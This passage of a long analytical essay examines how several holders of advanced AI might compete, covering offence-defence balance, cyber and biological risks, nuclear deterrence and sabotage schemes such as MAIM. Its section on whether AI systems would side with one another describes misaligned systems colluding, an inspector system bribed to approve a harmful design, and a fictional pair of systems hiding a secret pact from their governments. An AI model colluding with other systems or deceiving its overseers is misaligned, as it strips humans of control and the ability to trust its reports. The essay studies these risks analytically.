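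When all the systems are aligned, there are people on both sides, so these weaknesses are more evenly spread. An aggressive ruler is as mortal as anyone else, but one who is safe in a bunker and does not mind losing most of the population can make threats that an elected government cannot match. A state also cannot copy a first strike that has already destroyed it. It could only strike earlier itself, which leads back to the first-strike game. Strategy-stealing is therefore most convincing when power grows slowly, through investment or research, and much less convincing when a sudden attack can decide the outcome.

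### Would the systems side with one another?

Yudkowsky instead expects the AI systems to side with one another against people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and says that the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Having the systems check one another's work would not protect people. Suppose a system with the secret goal of filling the universe with staples designs a tiny machine. People ask a second system, whose secret goal is to make paperclips, to inspect it. The designer could promise half the universe to any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector could verify the promise, both systems would gain by deceiving the people.

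*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how such promises might work. The systems could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. It argues that people could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Stealing from people would not make a system look untrustworthy to its peers either, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief.

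*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without relying on mind-reading. It compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The two powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet often and understand each other well. The tribe loses because it seldom takes part in their talks. Whatever it offers one power becomes a bargaining chip there, and eventually the other power makes a better offer.

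Some of this may be a long way off. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects early AI systems to be too messy to understand by reading their code, so they would have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that a system's values may not fit into an explicit formula that can be merged with another's, and that systems may be unsure whether the code they see is genuine. But the colonial powers needed only frequent talks to exclude the tribe.

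Alignment is a bigger problem for the argument. *A Common-Sense Case* assumes that none of the systems "terminally care about us", meaning that none values people for their own sake. If A's system reliably tries to do what A wants, it has no reason to join a conspiracy against A. It might negotiate with B's system very quickly and in terms that A cannot follow, but it would do so on A's behalf. The staples-and-paperclips deal is possible only because both systems want something that their principals do not.

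A fictional scenario illustrates how much difference even one aligned system could make. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, secretly join forces and gain control of weapons around the world. They then offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3, an aligned system that serves the United States, in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The other two tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. The three systems design a fourth to enforce both agreements. The misaligned pair get three quarters of space, more than their strength would justify, because Elara-3 and its principals fear war more than the pair do.

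If all three systems had been aligned, the other governments would have known about the bargain and had a say in it. Even then, principals who minded a war less could still extract more from those who dreaded one, and the systems could still build a joint enforcer if their principals asked for it. Yudkowsky's point that advanced systems can make reliable bargains would then be a reason for hope, because the systems could use that ability to keep their principals at peace.

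The bargains could still exclude people who have no powerful system of their own. Colonial officials mostly served their own governments, and that loyalty did nothing for the people whose land they divided. Similarly, four powers with perfectly obedient systems could agree to share out the resources of every other country. Intent-aligned systems may lack the shared concern for humanity that one reader of *A Common-Sense Case* suggested would unite partly aligned systems, as democracy united the Allies in the Second World War. The remaining danger in Yudkowsky's warning is therefore to outsiders, and it comes from the powers as much as from their AI.

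### The premises in dispute

Herd and Barak both accept that someone may use a powerful system to do great harm, but they disagree about what a first attack can achieve. Herd's game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the attacker's chance of winning exceeds one half by more than the losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. When the advantage is smaller, or the principals are content with what they have, peace can last if they trust one another enough.

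Herd also disagrees with Barak and Christiano about growth. Herd's case for collapse requires that a small, hidden project can overtake everyone else or win without matching their strength. Barak and Christiano's case for balance requires that the larger group's lead in computing power and research carries over into defence before each new weapon is ready.

The case for balance also rests on the political premise that powers that want peace will act together against an attacker, even if the attacker is the strongest power. The case for collapse depends on how many principals would rather rule than share, and on whether the number of AI holders keeps growing. Spreading AI among more holders makes each less able to attack if an attack takes a large share of the world's resources, but it adds potential attackers if an attack takes few resources.

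## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The first-strike game treated the attacker's chance of winning as a given number, *p*. That chance depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, which is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing the attack. If an attacker must spend 3 million dollars to overcome 1 million dollars' worth of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

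### The security dilemma

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why this balance matters even to states that want no conquests. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. Putting bars on the windows of a house doesn't endanger the neighbours, but the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to protect its shipping could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

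The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when a state can tell which of the two its neighbour is preparing for. Jervis combines these conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states act like aggressors | Some mutual fear, but all can be fairly secure |
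| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but there is warning | Doubly stable |

Advanced AI probably belongs in the top row, because a system that can search its principal's software for weaknesses can also search a rival's, and no one can tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre which it is doing. Rivals will learn little about one another's intentions from what they build, so stability depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

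Jervis separates two questions about that advantage. One is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack, which affects arms races. Suppose each power can restore its safety by spending a third of what its rival has just added. If one side spends an extra 9 billion dollars, the other adds 3 billion, the first responds with 1 billion, and the added spending levels off at a total of about 13.5 billion. If each power must instead spend one and a half times what its rival has just added, the responses grow without limit.

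The other question is whether, with the weapons already built, it is better to strike first or to wait. The answer affects how states behave in a crisis. In 1914 Europe's leaders rushed to mobilise because they wrongly believed that whoever moved first could win quickly. Trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. War might still have come, but they would not have feared losing by waiting. Rival AI powers could make the same mistake if their systems overestimated what a first strike would achieve.

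A small shift towards defence does not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and less destructive. A quick war could still be devastating if it involved an engineered plague.

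### How the balance changes as both sides invest

One might expect the balance to stay the same if attackers and defenders both double their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it often does not. One of their models concerns *zero-days*, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. On average, the attacker is left with

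zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column, derived from the same assumptions, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Average zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once both search a lot, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker's extra effort is wasted. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

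They find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose a border has ten crossing points with room for one division at each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender has to spread its army across all ten, while the attacker can concentrate. If each side has one division, the attacker sends its whole division to one crossing, where it faces a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of a division gets through. With three divisions each, 1.2 get through, and with five each, none do. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts that ended before the Belgian border, may have failed partly because France could not afford to finish it.

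If AI multiplies the efforts of both sides, it may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. The last column of the table shows how late the benefit to defenders could come. An attacker that needs only one flaw does as well when each side finds nine as when each finds one. But powers with similar AI systems may tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where two copies of one system search the same code and the defender fixes everything at once, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit, however hard both sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that such overlap would favour defence. Their basic model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it.

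The balance between attack and defence also depends on the aim, the form of conflict and the opponents. Suppose that attacking power A costs four times as much as defending it, because A is mountainous, while attacking power B costs a fifth as much as defending it. If A spends a dollar on defence, it cancels $4 of B's attack, but if A spends that dollar on attack, B must spend $5 on defence to cancel it. A therefore gets more for its money from attack, even though its own territory is easy to hold. B does too, because A must spend 25 cents to cancel a dollar of B's attack, while a dollar of B's defence cancels only 20 cents of A's attack.

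### When one weak front is enough

Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which Herd cites, concludes that the first holders of advanced AI need a pivotal act only if at least one means of attack is cheap or quiet to develop and favours either the attacker or the cleverer side. If no such means of attack exists, many fairly well aligned systems could defeat an attack by even the strongest system, provided it is not too far ahead of the next best and the systems do not collude.

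Cost matters because expensive weapons are easier to ban. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, but they require scarce uranium and are complicated to develop, so only about nine states have them. If anyone could make them cheaply from common materials, the world would have very little hope of stopping their spread or use.

Tyre illustrates the difference between cleverness and material strength with a battle between two fleets of drones. The AI system that controls one fleet has a "smartness" of 100 and the other has 150, so the second uses better tactics. If the first fleet can make up for this by being 10 per cent larger, air combat favours *material advantage*. If it would need to be a hundred times larger, air combat favours *intelligence advantage*, and extra drones offer little protection.

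The best American and Chinese models are some months apart, and a lead of a few months might be decisive in a contest that strongly favours intelligence. Powers with equally capable systems would have no such gap to exploit. Barak expects that the side with most of the computing power can contain a hostile minority, and he is most likely to be right where material strength matters more.

Tyre thinks a suitable means of attack probably exists, because the attacker chooses where to fight. The defender therefore faces the attack its opponent thinks most likely to work, rather than an average one, which is a form of *adverse selection*. Suppose there are eight ways to attack a country, each costing 10 billion dollars, and that defending against each costs 2 billion. Although each defence costs a fifth as much as the attack it stops, the defender must spend 16 billion to cover all eight, while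 the attacker spends 10 billion on one. An unforeseen ninth method would still get through. A cleverer side could also start in a field where cleverness is enough to win, such as financial trading, and use the proceeds to become materially stronger everywhere else.

But the argument also requires that success on a weak front decide the whole conflict, or at least do unacceptable harm, before the defender can move its resources to meet the attack.

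Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gives one reason to doubt that this is usually possible. Russia could choose where and how to attack a weaker neighbour and still did not win quickly. A reader who raised this example with Tyre argued that few weapons have no defence against them, and that most of those dominate only one part of a war. German submarines badly hurt Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre is unsure what to make of the objection, but replies that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons if destruction had been its aim. Most aggressors want to take what their victims have, whereas Tyre suspects that advanced AI systems would more often fight to remove a future competitor. If the systems are obedient, their reasons for fighting depend on what their principals want. A ruler might use a weapon that ruins a neighbour's factories out of fear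 of what they will soon produce, but not if the aim is to capture them.

Attackers also have to defend, because an invader must hold the land it has taken and a hacking group must protect its own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also exposes whoever uses it. Conversely, Jervis observes that the strength of defence in the First World War helped Germany, because Britain and France could not push its army out of the parts of France it had already occupied. But an attacker does not have to worry about a counter-attack if it has nothing to protect or if its first strike ends the war.

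The need for secrecy also makes attack harder. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak points out that someone seeking dangerous help from an AI model needs to get past its refusals only once, but must avoid detection in every query. If a plot takes 50 steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the plotter has only about an 8 per cent chance of finishing it unnoticed. This protection is strongest when the plotter depends on somebody else's system. Outsiders can see much less of what a rival state does with its own system in its own data centres.

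### Whether AI would break the historical pattern

Past technological revolutions do not seem to have given attackers a lasting advantage. War deaths per capita rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have not made the internet unusable. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

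These totals can hide shifts in the advantage between attack and defence. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could knock down their walls, and barbed wire and machine guns favoured defenders again in 1914. Rulers adjust to such changes by choosing different wars or raising larger armies, so the death rate is a poor measure of how hard it is to attack. Individuals can also become more dangerous while the balance between states stays stable. A lone killer can murder far more people in an hour today than in 1640.

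In the past, the other side eventually found an answer to a dominant weapon. Longbows and firearms made armoured knights vulnerable, and navies organised convoys to protect merchant ships from submarines. Tyre expects something different this time, mainly because of speed. Tyre expects each new generation of AI scientists to open up new kinds of weapon within months, "re-rolling the dice" on whether attack has the advantage.

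Suppose that a dangerous new weapon appears every 40 years and defenders take four years to develop and install a defence, so they are exposed for a tenth of the time. If inventions come 20 times faster, as one of Barak's readers feared, but each defence still takes four years, a new weapon appears every two years and the defenders are always exposed, usually to two weapons at once. If AI also speeds up defence 20 times, each defence takes about ten weeks, and the defenders are again exposed for a tenth of the time.

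The danger therefore depends on whether defence can speed up as much as invention. Devising a countermeasure may become very fast, but testing it, manufacturing it and persuading millions of people to install it may still be slow.

### Computer security

Software provides the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders both already use advanced AI. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it uncertain which side benefits more, and said the answer would depend partly on who gets access to the models. Two months later Anthropic began a large practical test called Project Glasswing. The company withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

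*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

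Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separately assesses how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws and how well it exploits them. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 average in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search, including up to 100 million dollars of credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

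Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at finding problems than those tools. The result also fits the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders have searched so thoroughly that a better searcher finds little. Most software is far from that stage. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

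Defenders are now finding software flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report, says that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic had separately reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and 75 had been fixed. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another of Anthropic's models.

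In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the security analyst Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months, out of 26,153 possible flaws found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity also found that the model's severity ratings were too high. Of the flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. So the backlog is less alarming than the raw total suggests, but still large.

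*Dynamic Attack Surfaces (2026)* gives a mathematical reason to worry about such a backlog. In its model, attackers multiply around each flaw until somebody finds and patches it. The expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so speeding up one cannot make up for slowness in the other.

Early access nevertheless seems to have helped the companies that received it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms outside it. Relative to the outsiders, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, reported about half as many in these firms' code and more in other companies' code.

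The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. If attackers exploited 6 flaws out of 100 before and 6 out of 300 afterwards, the share would fall from 6 to 2 per cent even if Glasswing had prevented no attacks. Mosk's result is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that Glasswing reduced the number of attacks. Attackers were getting better tools at the same time, so Glasswing may have prevented a rise in attacks.

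The head start was short. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. By June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were warning of faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the partners no longer thought such abilities could be confined to well-meaning users.

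Attackers have since exploited the delay between the release of a software fix and its installation. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes an automated system that attacked already-patched flaws without human input. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries that a single operator's AI agents broke into using flaws disclosed only days earlier. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that the operator used a cheap model that anyone can download. The victims were breached because they were slow to update their software, and a more capable AI system would have helped them only if they had let it install the updates.

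*Certifying Ghosts (2026)* reports an earlier experiment that bears on how two sides with the same AI would fare. It set AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 contests. The defenders patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while the attackers used 28.3 per cent to gain a first foothold. But when the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it stopped every intrusion and kept the service running, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, though with so few contests, a moderate advantage for either side could have gone undetected. In other trials described in the paper, attackers succeeded between 0 and 55 per cent of the time against defending systems that responded in real time, and a small model that a company could run on its own machines defended as well as a leading one.

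These results suggest that equally equipped powers could defend their most important systems fairly well if they patched quickly. But some powers will not be equally equipped. *Sovereign by necessity? (2026)* considers a country whose adversaries attack with the best AI while its own defenders cannot get it because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export controls. Glasswing favoured American firms, and Mosk warns that restricted access makes software security unequal between countries. Under Jervis's security dilemma, China could reasonably see an American programme to repair American software as a threat, because a country that fears hacking less can hack others more freely.

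### Biology

Biology looks more favourable to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that attack and defence are asymmetric in this field, though future technology might shift the balance towards defence. An infectious disease spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to reach people one by one. If infections double every four days, a delay of 40 days means about a thousand times as many cases. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days in January 2020, but testing it took most of the year. AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would save only a few days unless it also shortened trials and manufacturing.

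Some defences, such as clean indoor air, good protective masks and early detection, work against many infections, so they do not depend on knowing the disease in advance. They weaken the adverse-selection argument because, in the example of the eight fronts, the defender would cover several fronts by paying for one defence.

Two states with equal biological skills would also have a reason for restraint, since a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. A state that had secretly protected its own population would lose that reason, because it could attack more safely. If every state shared the protection, an attack would be less useful. Neither reason for restraint would do much to stop someone who does not care about surviving.

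### Missiles and drones

Missile defence seems to get harder as both arsenals grow. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D* interceptors, shared equally among them. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of stopping its missile, and a missile that gets through has a chance *Q* of hitting the target:

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

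Suppose interceptors work 90 per cent of the time and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, but a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. To keep the average at one hit in the larger attack, the defender would need three interceptors for every missile. It cannot keep adding interceptors indefinitely, because they would get in one another's way.

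Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that growing drone swarms will help attackers at first and defenders later. Drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might block every route to a target.

Armed swarms were speculative in 2019. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were both using drones in enormous numbers, and the front moved slowly. Drones can find and strike troops well behind the lines, which makes it dangerous to gather a large force in one place, as the attacker in the invasion model needs to do. But in June 2025 Ukraine used small, cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers at distant airbases. Two powers with equal fleets of drones might therefore be unable to seize each other's territory but still able to wreck each other's airfields, power stations and data centres.

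## Deterrence between the major powers

A state that cannot block an attack on its power stations or data centres may still deter it by convincing the attacker that the attack isn't worth making. *Deterrence by denial* means making the attack likely to fail, for instance with better defences, decoys or spare equipment. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to retaliate, whether or not the attack succeeds.

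### What a threat needs

Suppose an attack has a 0.3 chance of gaining 100, so it is worth 30 on average. If the attacker also faces a 0.2 chance of losing 200 to retaliation, its expected loss is 40, and it does better not to attack. If that chance is only 0.1, the expected loss is 20 and the attack is worth making. The threat of retaliation no longer deters the attack when the chance falls below 0.15.

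Retaliation requires that the victim can identify the attacker, that its weapons survive the attack, and that its leaders are willing to use them. To be deterred, the attacker must believe all this in advance. Suppose it puts the three chances at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The chance of retaliation is then their product, 0.2, which is enough to deter it. If AI helps the attacker disguise itself, so that the first chance falls to 0.4, the product falls to 0.1 and the same arsenal no longer deters the attack. The victim could compensate through denial, which means making the attack less likely to succeed. With a 0.1 chance of retaliation, the attack is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success drops below 0.2.

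The political scientist Karl Mueller applies these ideas to attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Denial has little effect on attacks that cost almost nothing, because a hacker can keep trying even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. It is also expensive, since the defender must pay in advance to protect chip factories, power lines, software and staff. Punishment may be cheaper, but retaliation in kind is often not enough, because a country that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, but few would believe a threat of nuclear war over one destroyed power transformer. Mueller expects that some attacks will always be too small or too ambiguous to bring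 a nuclear response, and that nobody will know the exact threshold in advance.

Threats also deter an attack only if the would-be attacker can tolerate leaving its rival alone. The calculations above assumed that a government neither gains nor loses by not attacking. With a 0.2 chance of retaliation, attacking loses 10 on average, but a government that expected to lose 15 by doing nothing would still prefer to attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which went to war out of strategic desperation, and recommends combining threats with reassurance, such as exchanging technology or being more open about what a country is building.

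### Would AI undo nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons meet the requirements for punishment unusually well. Satellites and radar show where a missile came from, submarines are hard to find, and the damage would be so great that an attacker must take even a small chance of retaliation seriously. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 200, a 0.3 per cent chance of it cancels an expected gain of 30.

James Fearon, who studies the causes of war, explains in the same collection why this changed international politics. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population. Before 1945, a country like it would have needed a strong ally to survive, but now no one can safely invade it. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear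 crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is much weaker. So a country that AI made ten times richer would still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed neighbour.

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons surviving a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could expose submarines and mobile missile launchers, or perfect missile defence. A system that combined sonar, satellite images and intercepted radio signals might track every launcher at once. Better interceptors could then stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. AI might also hack the networks leaders use to send orders.

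Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat both the disarming strike and the perfect shield. A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of a state's nuclear weapons, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 submarines and mobile launchers, its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each one. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, so its AI, however intelligent, would have to estimate the odds for thousands of steps that nobody had ever tried together.

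The defender can make its launchers harder to find by building decoys and choosing the launchers' routes at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow. Missile defence faces similar problems, since attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver warheads by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as smugglers bring in drugs.

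The calculation for 50 launchers understates the threat from hacking because it assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. If all 50 rely on the same software, one flaw could disable them together. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly, and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must travel by radio. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government. Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, but considers such an AI fanciful.

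Fearon makes a strong case that the first state with advanced AI could not disarm the others. The case is stronger when every power has such a system, because the defender's AI can design the decoys. But the countermeasures take time to build, and some are dangerous in themselves. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be called back. The argument also applies only to nuclear states. Of the four rivals imagined at the start, the company has no nuclear weapons and the small state probably has none.

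Fear of a first strike can do harm even when it is unfounded, as it did in 1914. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a weaker state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Fearon considers mutual fear in a crisis more worrying than a planned attack, but expects that if AI makes hacking easier, no commander can be sure a complicated operation will work, so starting one becomes riskier. This doubt should restrain a government planning a first strike, but it could encourage a government to strike first if it fears its own missiles will soon stop working.

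Rivals therefore share an interest in keeping one another's nuclear forces secure. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the United States and China would each prefer the other's nuclear command systems to be well protected, even though each might like to be able to break into them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival's getting advanced AI first does not justify extreme measures. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to take such measures anyway, and propose a way to keep them under control. Their scheme, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* or MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. It works as follows:

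1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could overpower every rival.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would not do so.
3. They can see such a project coming and wreck it, because it needs enormous data centres.
4. Each power therefore threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.
5. Each expects its own bid to fail, so none makes one.

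The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that sees its rival take the first steps has a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, the powers would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and allow AI-assisted inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible.

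In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM rests on the threat to stop a dangerous project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack. MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial. The saboteur does not need to identify an attacker or keep weapons safe through a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

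Even so, the saboteur has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time and no single improvement clearly justifies an attack. A state could also hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and even when rivals can see a data centre, they cannot tell from that how capable the AI inside it is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's leading projects use buildings so large and hot that they are hard to bury, and that intelligence services will spy on the projects in any case.

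They propose an "intelligence recursion" as the *red line* that would trigger sabotage. In such a recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. David Abecassis replies in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this line comes too late, because the state is by then already close to superintelligence and the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that stage at months to years, and that governments can agree on earlier lines once they have inspections. They add that a threat can be effective without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

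Inspections would help with both problems, but it is unclear how to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project at the right moment unless it can already see what is happening inside. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would look more like blackmail. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would mean giving up or delaying many of the benefits of AI.

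Sabotage might also do too little damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if somebody corrupts the model, they can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down.

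Delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is huge. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 50 and success is worth 1,000. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, the bid still yields a net gain of 150 on average. Denial alone would deter the bid only if it cut that chance below 5 per cent. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well try.

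Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival continues its AI project. The rival must spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose less provocative methods. If it ignores every warning, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue at all costs if it expected a strong response. This partly changes the scheme, because a response strong enough to stop a determined state would probably include attacks beyond the AI project. MAIM would then depend on punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate.

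The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out its threat to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States protects its AI projects, keeps their progress secret and promises massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race for superintelligence would tempt states to attack even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that agreed warnings and limits at least make this temptation less dangerous. That is a fair defence of having rules, but it doesn't show that rivals would follow them if they thought their survival was at stake.

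### Sabotage among powers that already have AI

The scheme is meant for a world where nobody has superintelligence yet. If several powers already have very capable, obedient systems, it can no longer prevent such systems from existing, but it could still discourage any one power from pulling far ahead. An unsigned comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the danger to a state comes from a rival's lead, not the rival's absolute ability. If the powers expected to stay level, they would have little reason to sabotage one another.

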